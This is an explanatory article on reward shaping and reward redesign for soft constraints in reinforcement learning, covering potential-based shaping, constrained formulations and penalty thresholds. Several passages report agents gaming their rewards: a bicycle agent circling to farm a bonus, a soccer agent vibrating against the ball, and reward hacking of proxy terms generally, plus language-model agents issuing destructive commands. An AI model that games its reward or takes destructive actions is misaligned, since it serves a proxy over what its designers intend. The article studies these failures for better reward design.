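# Reward shaping and reward redesign for soft constraints in reinforcement learning

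## Rewards, soft constraints and three meanings of optimality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A designer sets the reward, and the first attempt often produces behaviour the designer dislikes. For example, a delivery robot might reach the door on time but trample the flowers on the way. The obvious remedy is to change the reward. Some changes only speed up learning and provably leave the best behaviour as it was, while others alter which behaviour is best, on purpose or by accident. Much of the debate about rewards is about which kind of change a requirement like "keep off the flowers" calls for.

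### The basic model

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s' | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, R(s, a, s') is the reward for that move, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

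A policy is a rule for acting. It gives π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. An agent that follows a policy collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward that arrives k steps from now is thus multiplied by γ^k. Murphy (2025), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. If the length of the task is fixed and known, γ can be 1.

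The value function gives the return that an agent can expect on average (E stands for that average) if it starts in state s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The Q-function also fixes the first action:

Q^π(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

An optimal policy π* has the highest expected return. Given its Q-function, Q*, we can recover an optimal policy by picking the action with the highest Q* value in each state. A policy is optimal only for a particular reward function R, and most of the confusion over "optimality" comes from forgetting this.

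### A robot and a flower bed

A small example shows where the disagreements lie. A robot carries a parcel to a door. It earns 10 on arrival and loses 1 for every step. From its starting point it can cross a flower bed, walk around it, or quit immediately. Every attempt is short, so γ is 1.

| Choice at the start | Steps | Return | Tramples the flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross the bed | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | yes |
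| Take the detour | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | no |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | no |

The returns in the table are also the values of Q* at the start. The highest is 6, and the only optimal policy goes straight through the flowers. The task reward is the reward function before the designer adds or changes anything, here 10 for arrival and −1 per step. The intended objective is what the designer wants, a parcel at the door and an intact flower bed, but the task reward reflects only the parcel.

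Discounting would not make the robot take the detour around the flowers. At γ = 0.9, crossing the bed returns about 3.85 and the detour about 1.22. At γ = 0.8, the detour's return drops to roughly −0.4, which is worse than quitting, so a robot that had to keep off the bed would do best to leave the parcel undelivered.

### Shaping and redesign

A designer might add a term to this reward for either of two purposes. Reward shaping guides the agent so that it learns faster. A robot that begins by moving at random may need many attempts to reach the door, and a small bonus for getting closer lets it learn before it gets there. Reward redesign aims to change which policy scores highest. If the designer subtracts 3 for crossing the bed, that route's score falls from 6 to 3, which is below the detour's 4.

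In the classic result on shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding a shaping reward built as a difference of potentials (numbers attached to states) leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This property is called policy invariance.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) probably gives the cleanest formal statement of redesign. The designer starts with an original reward function and a list of admissible actions for each state, and looks for a new reward function under which every nearly optimal deterministic policy is admissible. The designer prefers one that stays numerically close to the original and leads to a policy that scores well on the original. The second preference matters because a reward of 7 for quitting would also keep the robot off the flowers, but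 the robot would then deliver no parcels. A good redesign is easy to find in the flower-bed example, but the paper proves that the general problem is NP-hard even to approximate, so an efficient method that always comes close to the smallest sufficient change is unlikely to exist. The difficulty arises because the number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

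Few authors keep the terms "reward shaping" and "reward redesign" apart. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reserves "reward shaping" for changes that do not alter the optimal policy. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on tutoring software, uses the same term for a baseline that subtracts 0.5 times one learning-related cost and 1.0 times another from a reward for student engagement. This is redesign, and the paper warns that such a sum does not guarantee that the costs stay within their limits. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, is more careful. It notes that its bonuses are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, and that a bonus on every step can reward an agent for putting off finishing.

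The difference between purpose and effect matters in practice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used shaping. The added terms encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, for instance, or not to change lanes. These are hints about how to drive well, but they can be bad hints. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues worry most that this kind of shaping can look successful because the agent learns faster, when the designer has unknowingly changed the ranking of policies and lowered the best performance the agent can reach. They advise designers to define the true reward and the shaping reward separately and to report the return under each.

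### Soft and hard constraints

"Keep off the flowers" can be a hard or a soft constraint. No gain in reward can justify breaking a hard constraint. A soft constraint may be broken when keeping it would sacrifice too much reward. Suppose the penalty for crossing the flowers is still 3, and building work lengthens the detour to 9 steps, giving it a return of 1. Under the soft constraint, the robot now crosses, because crossing has a higher return of 3. Under a hard constraint, it takes the detour. If the detour grew to 12 steps, its return would be −2, and quitting would be the best choice under the hard constraint.

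*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision between cars or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid, and soft constraints where the constraint expresses a preference or the system can recover. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images in game-like worlds, implements both. In one scenario, the agent collects weapons. If it carries too many, it slows down under the soft constraint, while under the hard constraint it drops everything and has to start collecting again.

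Usage varies here too. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, set out three levels of safety for a constraint of the form c ≤ 0, where c measures the violation at one step. At the strictest level, c ≤ 0 holds at every step. At the middle level it holds with at least some stated probability p. At the loosest level, which they call soft, the designer merely encourages it, and they describe two ways to do so. One allows a violation of size ε and charges for it in the objective. The other puts a cap d on the expected total:

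E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

"Soft" can describe either a penalty for each violation or a budget that limits the average number of violations, and the two can lead to different behaviour. A robot penalised for each crossing weighs the penalty against the steps it would save, whereas a robot with a budget of one crossing per ten deliveries on average may use it up even when each crossing saves very little. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) uses "soft" for the budget, because a limit on expected violations still allows some.

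Optimality can also mean satisfying requirements in order of priority. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) uses a driving task as its motivating example, in which a car must never hit a wall and must complete a lap. Five further requirements, including smooth steering and a speed within bounds, are soft constraints that count only as long as they do not interfere with the first two. If the task were delivery instead of a lap, the agent would cross the flowers only if no other route could get the parcel to the door, however many extra steps the detour took.

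The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that soft constraints dominate research on safe reinforcement learning. Their main attraction is that the agent learns about safety from experience, so they don't require a model of the environment. The drawback is that the agent can try any action while it learns, including harmful ones.

### What "without breaking optimality" can mean

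Suppose the designer asks for a change that keeps the robot off the flowers "without breaking optimality". This request has at least three reasonable interpretations, which are not equivalent in the flower-bed example.

One is policy invariance. Write Opt(R) for the set of policies that are optimal under the task reward R, and F for the added reward. The request is then for

Opt(R + F) = Opt(R)

Under this standard, the task reward defines what is best. Crossing the bed was the only optimal policy before the change, so it must remain the only one afterwards.

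Another reading asks for the best policy among those that respect the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define an optimal policy in this way:

π* = the policy in Π̂ with the highest expected return, where Π̂ = {π : f(π) ≤ 0}

The function f measures how far a policy exceeds the limit, and Π̂ is the set of policies that stay within it. The survey covers seven common choices of f, from a cap on expected total cost to a requirement that must hold at every step with probability 1. If the limit is zero crossings, Π̂ contains the detour and quitting, and the detour is optimal with a return of 4. Crossing earns 6 points of task reward, but it is outside Π̂, so the 2-point difference does not count as a loss by this standard.

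Finally, the designer may mean that the robot should serve the intended objective, whatever the written reward is. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that a Markov decision process defines optimal behaviour for a given reward but does not specify where that reward came from. They therefore separate the true reward from the proxy reward, which the designer writes down. A design is good if an agent that optimises the proxy does well by the true reward. In their example, which resembles the flower bed, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible, and she tests it on lawns and dirt paths. Once deployed, the robot meets lava, which her reward function does not cover, and it may drive straight in.

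The same can happen with the flowers if the detour runs over a row of seedlings that the robot's camera does not classify as flowers. The detour is then the best policy within the stated limit, but the designer is still unhappy. A more careful specification would help here, though perhaps not in general. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, and that in practice agents therefore always optimise an approximation of it.

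### The central tension

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes safety constraints and optimality as "important but sometimes conflicting criteria". In the flower-bed example they conflict completely, which limits what shaping can do. Suppose that every policy in Opt(R) violates the constraint. If adding a reward F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, then every policy in Opt(R + F) also violates the constraint, whatever form F takes.

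The conflict is milder if some optimal policies respect the constraint and others do not. With a detour of 4 steps, both routes would return 6. Policy-preserving shaping would keep them tied, and the agent could settle on either. Only when every optimal policy already respects the constraint is invariance all that the designer needs. (All of this concerns policies that are optimal. An agent that stops learning early may end up with some other policy, and shaping can influence which.)

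A designer who wants the detour to be optimal must therefore either let the set of optimal policies change or impose the limit outside the reward. Researchers and practitioners have taken four positions. Some add only shaping that provably preserves the optimal policies, and if the best policy is unacceptable, they look for the fault in the task reward. Others penalise the unwanted behaviour in order to change which policy is best. Advocates of constrained Markov decision processes leave the task reward alone and state the limit separately, as a cap on expected cost. Sceptics distrust every added term because each is another proxy that an agent may learn to satisfy at the expense of the intended objective, a failure known as reward hacking.

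## The case for shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. At first they gave it a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, with no matching penalty for turning back. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because on every circle it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

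The agent had learned well, since circling was a good policy under the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm had written. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer, where a designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The player then vibrates against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. In both cases the agent could collect the same added reward any number of times.

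### The loop in numbers

Toryn Klassen's 2016 slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduce the bicycle problem to four states in a row, with the goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted, so riding straight from the first state to the goal gives a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the three moves towards the last state. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so going forward and back adds 1 to the return. The direct route returns 106, but the agent can get 107 by going forward and back once along the way, and 108 by doing it twice. However large the goal reward is, the agent can always increase its return by going forward and back once more before it reaches the goal.

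Klassen's repair assigns each state a number called its potential. The four states have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Each move earns the task reward plus the change in potential. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now earns −4, so the lap nets −2, the same total as under the task reward alone.

| Reward | Forward move | Backward move | One lap | Direct ride |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
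| Task reward only | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus of 3 for forward moves | 2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potentials rising by 3 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

The bonus and the potential encourage forward moves equally. They differ only in that the potential takes the encouragement back when the agent retreats.

### The theorem and two proofs

Ng, Harada and Russell made this idea general in 1999. A shaping reward F is potential-based if some function Φ of the state exists such that

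F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that every F of this form gives policy invariance, Opt(R + F) = Opt(R), for any task reward and any transition probabilities. A designer can therefore rely on this invariance without knowing how the environment works.

The shorter proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) do in *Calculus on MDPs*. Over T steps the total is

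[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as well. (Tasks that do end need a condition on the potential of the final state.) What remains is

G' = G − Φ(s₀)

where G' is the return with shaping. The agent has no influence over its starting state s₀, so shaping shifts the return of every path from there by the same amount. Jenner and colleagues compare this to a conservative force field in physics, in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

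Ng, Harada and Russell's own proof works one step at a time. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-function by relating each state to the states that can follow it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')]

The maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

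Now write Q̂ for Q* − Φ. The two terms in the middle are F, so

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max Q̂(s', a')]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal Q-function under the shaped reward. In each state, Q̂ and Q* differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions, so the same actions are optimal under both rewards.

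The path argument gives slightly more, because nothing in it requires the policy to be optimal. Averaging over the paths of any policy π gives

Q'^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ(s) as a credit attached to the state, which every policy that starts there loses. *STARC* (2023) proves that when the starting state varies, each policy loses the average potential of the starting states. The gaps between policies therefore stay the same, so a policy that falls 0.5 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.5 short under the task reward. Preserving these gaps probably matters more in practice than preserving the optimal policy, since training rarely finds an exact optimum.

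By the same equations, a potential cannot make the detour around the flower bed better than crossing it. Crossing returned 6 and the detour returned 4. If the starting point has a potential of −4 and the end of the task has a potential of 0, the returns become 10 and 8. The difference is still 2, and no other choice of potentials removes it. Advocates of policy-preserving shaping see this as a merit, because the task reward determines which route is best and the potential only helps the robot find it.

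### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. According to the lecture notes *4 Inverse RL*, if F is not potential-based, then there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R. A bonus of another form can therefore be harmless in the task at hand, but it is not guaranteed to be harmless across tasks.

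The bicycle bonus shows the difference once we add discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 100, the direct ride returns about 103 with the bonus and looping forever returns about 51, so the bonus does no harm. If the goal is worth only 20, the direct ride returns about 25 while looping still returns 51, so the agent never arrives. Under the task reward alone, the direct ride would still be far better, returning about 16 compared with −100 for looping.

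Such a case always exists, roughly because when F is not potential-based, two endless paths from the same state collect different totals of F. Suppose the totals differ by 2, and we choose a task reward under which the path with less F is better by 1. An agent choosing between the two paths will prefer the worse one once F is added.

One might object that the converse covers absurd environments. The 1999 version assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any state might follow any other, and a robot might teleport across the room. Jenner and colleagues removed most of the force of this objection. They show that potentials are still the only safe additive term if the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, as long as the remaining ones leave room for the agent to have a choice: wherever two different next states are possible, different actions must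 be able to lead to them. A designer who knows that the robot moves on a grid, but not where the walls are, still has to use a potential. (Their proof assumes endless tasks with γ below 1, and bounded rewards.)

### Other changes that keep the optimal policies

A designer who knows the environment exactly has more freedom to change the reward without changing the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) catalogued these changes for problems with finitely many states and actions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They were studying how to infer rewards from behaviour, which is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. A designer can use the same catalogue to see which reward functions are interchangeable.

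The simplest change that leaves the best policy unchanged is to multiply every reward by a positive constant. Another, called S'-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both cases, the designer can change the rewards to 3 and −1.

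The widest class consists of the "optimality-preserving transformations". A new reward R₂ belongs to it if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for those actions that were optimal under the old reward. Ψ is then the optimal value function for the new reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that in a fixed environment this class contains every change that leaves the set of optimal policies as it was, and no others. The catch is that to check the condition, a designer has to know which actions are optimal, and that is what the agent was supposed to find out.

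| Change | Keeps the optimal policies | Keeps the ranking of all policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive scaling | in any environment | yes |
| Potential-based shaping | in any environment | yes |
| S'-redistribution | for the given transition probabilities | yes, for the same probabilities |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | for the given transition probabilities | not in general |

The last column is based on *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which states that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of the first three changes.

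A small penalty in the flower-bed example shows why the restriction to a given environment matters. If the designer subtracts 1.5 for crossing, that route returns 4.5, still more than the detour's 4, so the optimal policy is unchanged. But if someone opens a gate that shortens the detour to 5 steps, the detour returns 5 and becomes optimal, even though the task reward still favours crossing by 6 to 5. A potential would have kept crossing optimal in both cases. S'-redistribution can fail more severely. Skalse and colleagues show that a redistributed reward, equivalent to the original in the training environment, can have any average value for an action whose transition probabilities differ in deployment.

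They also looked at policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with how much better each action is. Potential-based shaping leaves these policies unchanged too. Scaling the rewards does not, because doubling every reward doubles the differences in value between actions and makes the choice less random.

### What makes a potential useful

So far any potential would do, including a useless one. To speed up learning, Ng, Harada and Russell suggest approximating V*, the optimal value function. If Φ = V* exactly, the optimal Q-function under shaping becomes

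Q'*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is 0 for an optimal action, and for any other action it is the negative of the return the agent loses by taking it.

In the flower-bed example, V* is 6 at the start. The first step across the bed leads to a state worth 7, so it earns −1 + 7 − 6 = 0. The first step of the detour leads to a state worth 5 and earns −1 + 5 − 6 = −2. Quitting earns 0 + 0 − 6 = −6. Each of these rewards is the difference between that choice's return and the best return, and the robot can observe it after one step instead of a whole trip. Parr makes the same point about value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recomputes the value of each state from the states that can follow it. With this potential and initial values of zero, it finishes after one round.

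Anyone who knows V* has already solved the problem, of course, so in practice the potential has to be a guess. The 1999 experiments in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* tried simple guesses in a grid world. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, at a cost of 1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. A step towards the goal therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress, which suggests

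Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in squares) / 0.8

The authors compared this potential, and another half as large, with no shaping. In a harder version the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. There the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags already collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is on average halfway through its current leg. With t = 40 and two flags in hand, the potential is −20. The authors also tried a more finely tuned estimate. In both worlds the agents learned faster with shaping, so a potential does not have to be very accurate to help.

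### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Eric Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), found a result that makes the guarantee look less mysterious and the speed-up less certain. It concerns Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each move from s to s' with reward r, it shifts the entry Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error

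δ = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Take two learners. One starts with the table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward F. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping. Feed both the same experiences, and suppose that up to some point their entries have changed by the same amounts, which we can write as D(s, a). The error of the shaped learner is

δ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

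The error of the other learner is

δ' = r + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

Φ(s') does not depend on a', so it can be taken out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both tables therefore change by the same amount again. The total changes to both tables start at zero, so by induction they stay equal.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most agents choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, so both learners behave identically. This includes agents that always take the action with the highest Q-value, those that occasionally try a random action instead, and those that choose actions with higher Q-values with higher probability.

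Wiewiora concludes that when states are discrete and values are stored in a table, a designer should add the potential to the starting values instead of using shaping. Shaping is still useful when states are continuous, because there is no table to fill in. The equivalence between shaping and initialization also helps explain why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Q-learning that explores enough converges to the same values wherever it starts, so a potential can affect only how learning reaches those values.

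That influence can be harmful. In deterministic goal-reaching tasks, an agent whose starting values are above the true ones finds the goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, while one whose starting values are too low may need exponential time. A poor potential can therefore make learning much slower, and an agent with a limited training budget might never reach the optimal policy. Parr concedes that a terrible potential wastes exploration, but considers the damage limited because the optimal policy stays the same. That seems right only if training continues long enough.

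Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Φ = V* on a 25 × 25 grid and found that learning speed depended heavily on the initial Q-values. With this potential, optimal actions are worth 0 and all others are worth less. If all Q-values start at 0, an optimal action still looks no better than untried actions after the agent tries it, so the agent keeps testing the others. Starting slightly below 0 avoids this because an optimal action's Q-value rises above the rest the first time the agent tries it. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites work that reaches a similar conclusion for agents that mix in random actions, which is that the effect of shaping depends on how optimistic the initial values are relative to the potential. It adds that some forms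 of shaping provably help agents that learn a model of their environment.

### Where potentials come from now

Designers still write many potentials by hand. For balancing a pole on a cart, Parr suggests using the negative of the pole's lean angle as the potential, so the agent learns that tipping is bad before the first crash. Other researchers derive potentials from demonstrations or from formal descriptions of the order in which the agent must reach subgoals. These methods all take expertise, and recent work tries to derive potentials from pretrained models instead.

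Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use models that take images and text as input. The designer writes a short description of the goal. During training, the system repeatedly picks two camera images from the agent's experience and asks the model which is closer to that goal. A second, small network learns a score r(s) that fits these preferences, and the potential is

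Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s))

with Φ = 0 in terminal states. The sigmoid squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Reaching the goal pays 1, so the factor 0.9 ensures that a final step into the goal still earns at least 0.1 after the agent gives up its potential. The potential changes as new labels come in, which an extension of the 1999 theorem allows.

They tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave, with five training runs per method on each task. The models were small, with 16 billion parameters for four tasks and 8 billion for the other three, and their labels were often wrong. The labels agreed with the true progress in 75.3% of comparisons for the microwave, 59.4% for the button and only 47.7% for a drawer, where always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On the four tasks with the larger model, it chose the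 second image at least 80% of the time, whatever that image showed.

The most informative comparison is with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a score from the same kind of preferences but uses it directly as reward. Müller and Kudenko added the task reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. Using the score directly as reward helped with the window and the microwave, but hindered good policies for the button, a stove burner and a light switch. The score improved on the task reward alone in all five tasks when it was used as a potential. For the button, it also outperformed a reward that humans had designed with access to the exact positions of the gripper and object. In the two tasks with labels no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly.

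Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with an artificial labeller whose error rate they could set, and ran each setting 20 times on a door-opening task. Learning clearly improved once the labels were 60% accurate. When every label was wrong, the potential pushed the agent away from the goal and hurt early learning, but the agent still learned to open the door.

This is good evidence that potentials protect a task reward from bad advice. But the tasks were favourable because their reward, 1 for each step with the object in its place, is very close to what the designer wants. If the task reward had left something out, adding a potential would not have corrected the omission.

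Some work on language models uses the shaping formula without the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to judge how far an agent has got in a long text-based task. Seven models picked the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The potential Φ is based on where each situation falls on an ordered list of milestones, which the authors draw up from the task description and one successful expert attempt. Average accuracy in placing situations on this list was 74.7%, against 15% to 20% for guessing. The agent receives γΦ(s') − Φ(s) at each step, and success rates were higher than with training on outcomes alone in every configuration compared.

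But Zhao and colleagues add up these rewards with a smaller discount, γρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The potentials then no longer cancel. For ρ strictly between 0 and 1, a situation k steps ahead, short of the last one, adds its potential to the return with weight

γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)^(k−1)

This is deliberate, so that the agent gets credit for making progress early. But it also means that the telescoping proof does not apply, and an agent can gain by lingering where the potential is high. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains a model to write computer-checked proofs, acknowledges a similar gap. It describes an ideal potential that rises along a correct proof and collapses at the first error. This potential requires the true value function, which could not be computed, so the paper treats the construction as a guide to what a good signal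 looks like and claims no formal guarantee.

Language models also write reward code faster than people can audit it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes automated checks of whether the added terms are potential-based, whether they treat terminal states correctly, and whether an agent can gain net reward from them by repeating a cycle of states. The cycle check would have caught the bonus that led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent to ride in circles.

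## The case for penalties that change the best policy

A penalty can make the robot prefer the detour over crossing the flower bed, which no potential can do. Suppose the designer subtracts w from the reward each time the robot crosses the bed. Crossing then returns 6 − w, while the detour still returns 4 and quitting still returns 0, so the detour becomes the best choice once w is above 2. If building work then blocks the detour, the robot crosses if w is below 6 and quits, abandoning the parcel, if w is above 6.

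| Penalty weight w | Detour open | Detour blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 | crosses | crosses |
| Between 2 and 6 | takes the detour | crosses |
| Above 6 | takes the detour | quits |

With a weight between 2 and 6, the penalty acts as a soft constraint should. The robot avoids the flowers when doing so loses little reward, and crosses them when it could not otherwise deliver the parcel. Above 6, the penalty acts as a hard constraint.

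Each step reduces the reward by 1, so the weight w is the maximum number of extra steps that the designer would have the robot walk to save the flowers. With w = 3, the robot takes a 6-step route around the flowers, has no preference if the route is 7 steps, and crosses the flowers if it is 8. A designer who wants a soft constraint has already accepted that some such limit exists, because otherwise "too much reward to sacrifice" would mean nothing. The penalty only makes the limit explicit, so that other people can argue about whether 3 steps per trampled bed is right.

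Adding a penalty to the reward also keeps the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, which any standard algorithm can handle. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Atari games with DQN, a widely used algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network. They changed the reward from r to r − λc, where c marks a violation, and kept λ fixed at a value between 0 and 0.01. Some of their constraints covered sequences of moves, such as left, right, left, right. The current game state does not show how much of such a sequence the agent has completed, so they tracked this with a small automaton and added its state to the agent's input.

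They also combined penalties with potentials. Their potential rises as a violation gets closer, so the agent incurs part of the penalty as it approaches and regains the lost reward if it retreats.

### Rules that the outcome does not reflect

Li and Shi (2026) argue in *RLVP* for using penalties to train language-model agents that act on people's behalf, for instance by phoning a bank. A reward for the outcome cannot teach such an agent to respect business hours, because breaking that rule does not make the task fail and may even help. Simple code can detect the violation, but judging automatically whether the agent is making progress is hard.

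They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on command-line tasks, with and without a penalty for destructive commands such as deleting whole directories. The penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Success rates were 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Success was too rare for the test to show much about how far a penalty reduces performance. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, which the agents could mostly solve, success stayed high while violations fell almost to zero.

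Besides the penalty, Li and Shi gave credit for complying with each rule, started training with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and phased out the extra terms once the agent complied. Without the credits and demonstrations, the penalty did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap. The flower-bed robot can fall into it too, because without the reward of 10 for arrival, quitting is the best policy for every w. Li and Shi therefore advise designers to penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never to penalise a lack of progress, since an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.

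### How large a penalty must be to rule out failure

Some requirements have no acceptable price. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues worked out how large a penalty must be to enforce them. They assume deterministic dynamics and a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Some other states are already doomed, because every path from them leads to failure, as when a robot has just driven off a ledge. If a doomed agent always fails within T steps, there is a finite threshold p*. Every penalty above p* makes all optimal policies avoid failure wherever that is still possible, and these policies also earn the most task reward that any safe policy can. The threshold is

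p* = (B + Δ/γ − V) / γ^T

B is an upper bound on the return that an agent can collect before it fails, once failure is unavoidable. V is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state where safety is still possible. Δ is the largest amount by which the immediate reward of an unsafe action can exceed that of a safe one. The numerator measures how much the agent could gain by failing if there were no penalty. The denominator accounts for delay, since the penalty may arrive T steps after the mistake, when discounting has multiplied it by γ^T. With T = 10, this multiplies the required penalty by about 3 if γ is 0.9 and by about 165 if γ is 0.6.

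Their example is a robot on a shelf. It receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but +1 per unit of time while falling off, and it receives the penalty when it hits the ground. With their values for the shelf, the robot's speed and the discounting, the penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time, 39 if it lasts 3 and 295 if it lasts 5. Penalising the earliest sign of inevitable failure, here leaving the shelf, therefore helps.

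The size of the penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the right altitude, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near that altitude at any speed, they also rewarded satellites moving too fast to be saved, and the required penalty rose to 111. A reward function that instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use required a penalty of 136, because it made some safe states unattractive.

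The penalty in this theorem has no upper limit, because a safe policy never incurs it and raising it does not change the return of safe policies. In the flower bed example, the weight also had to stay below 6 because the designer wanted the robot to cross in some circumstances. The theorem also assumes that the designer tolerates no risk of failure. If the designer allows a small risk, the matching penalty generally makes the safe and risky actions equally good, so the reward does not keep the agent within the allowed risk.

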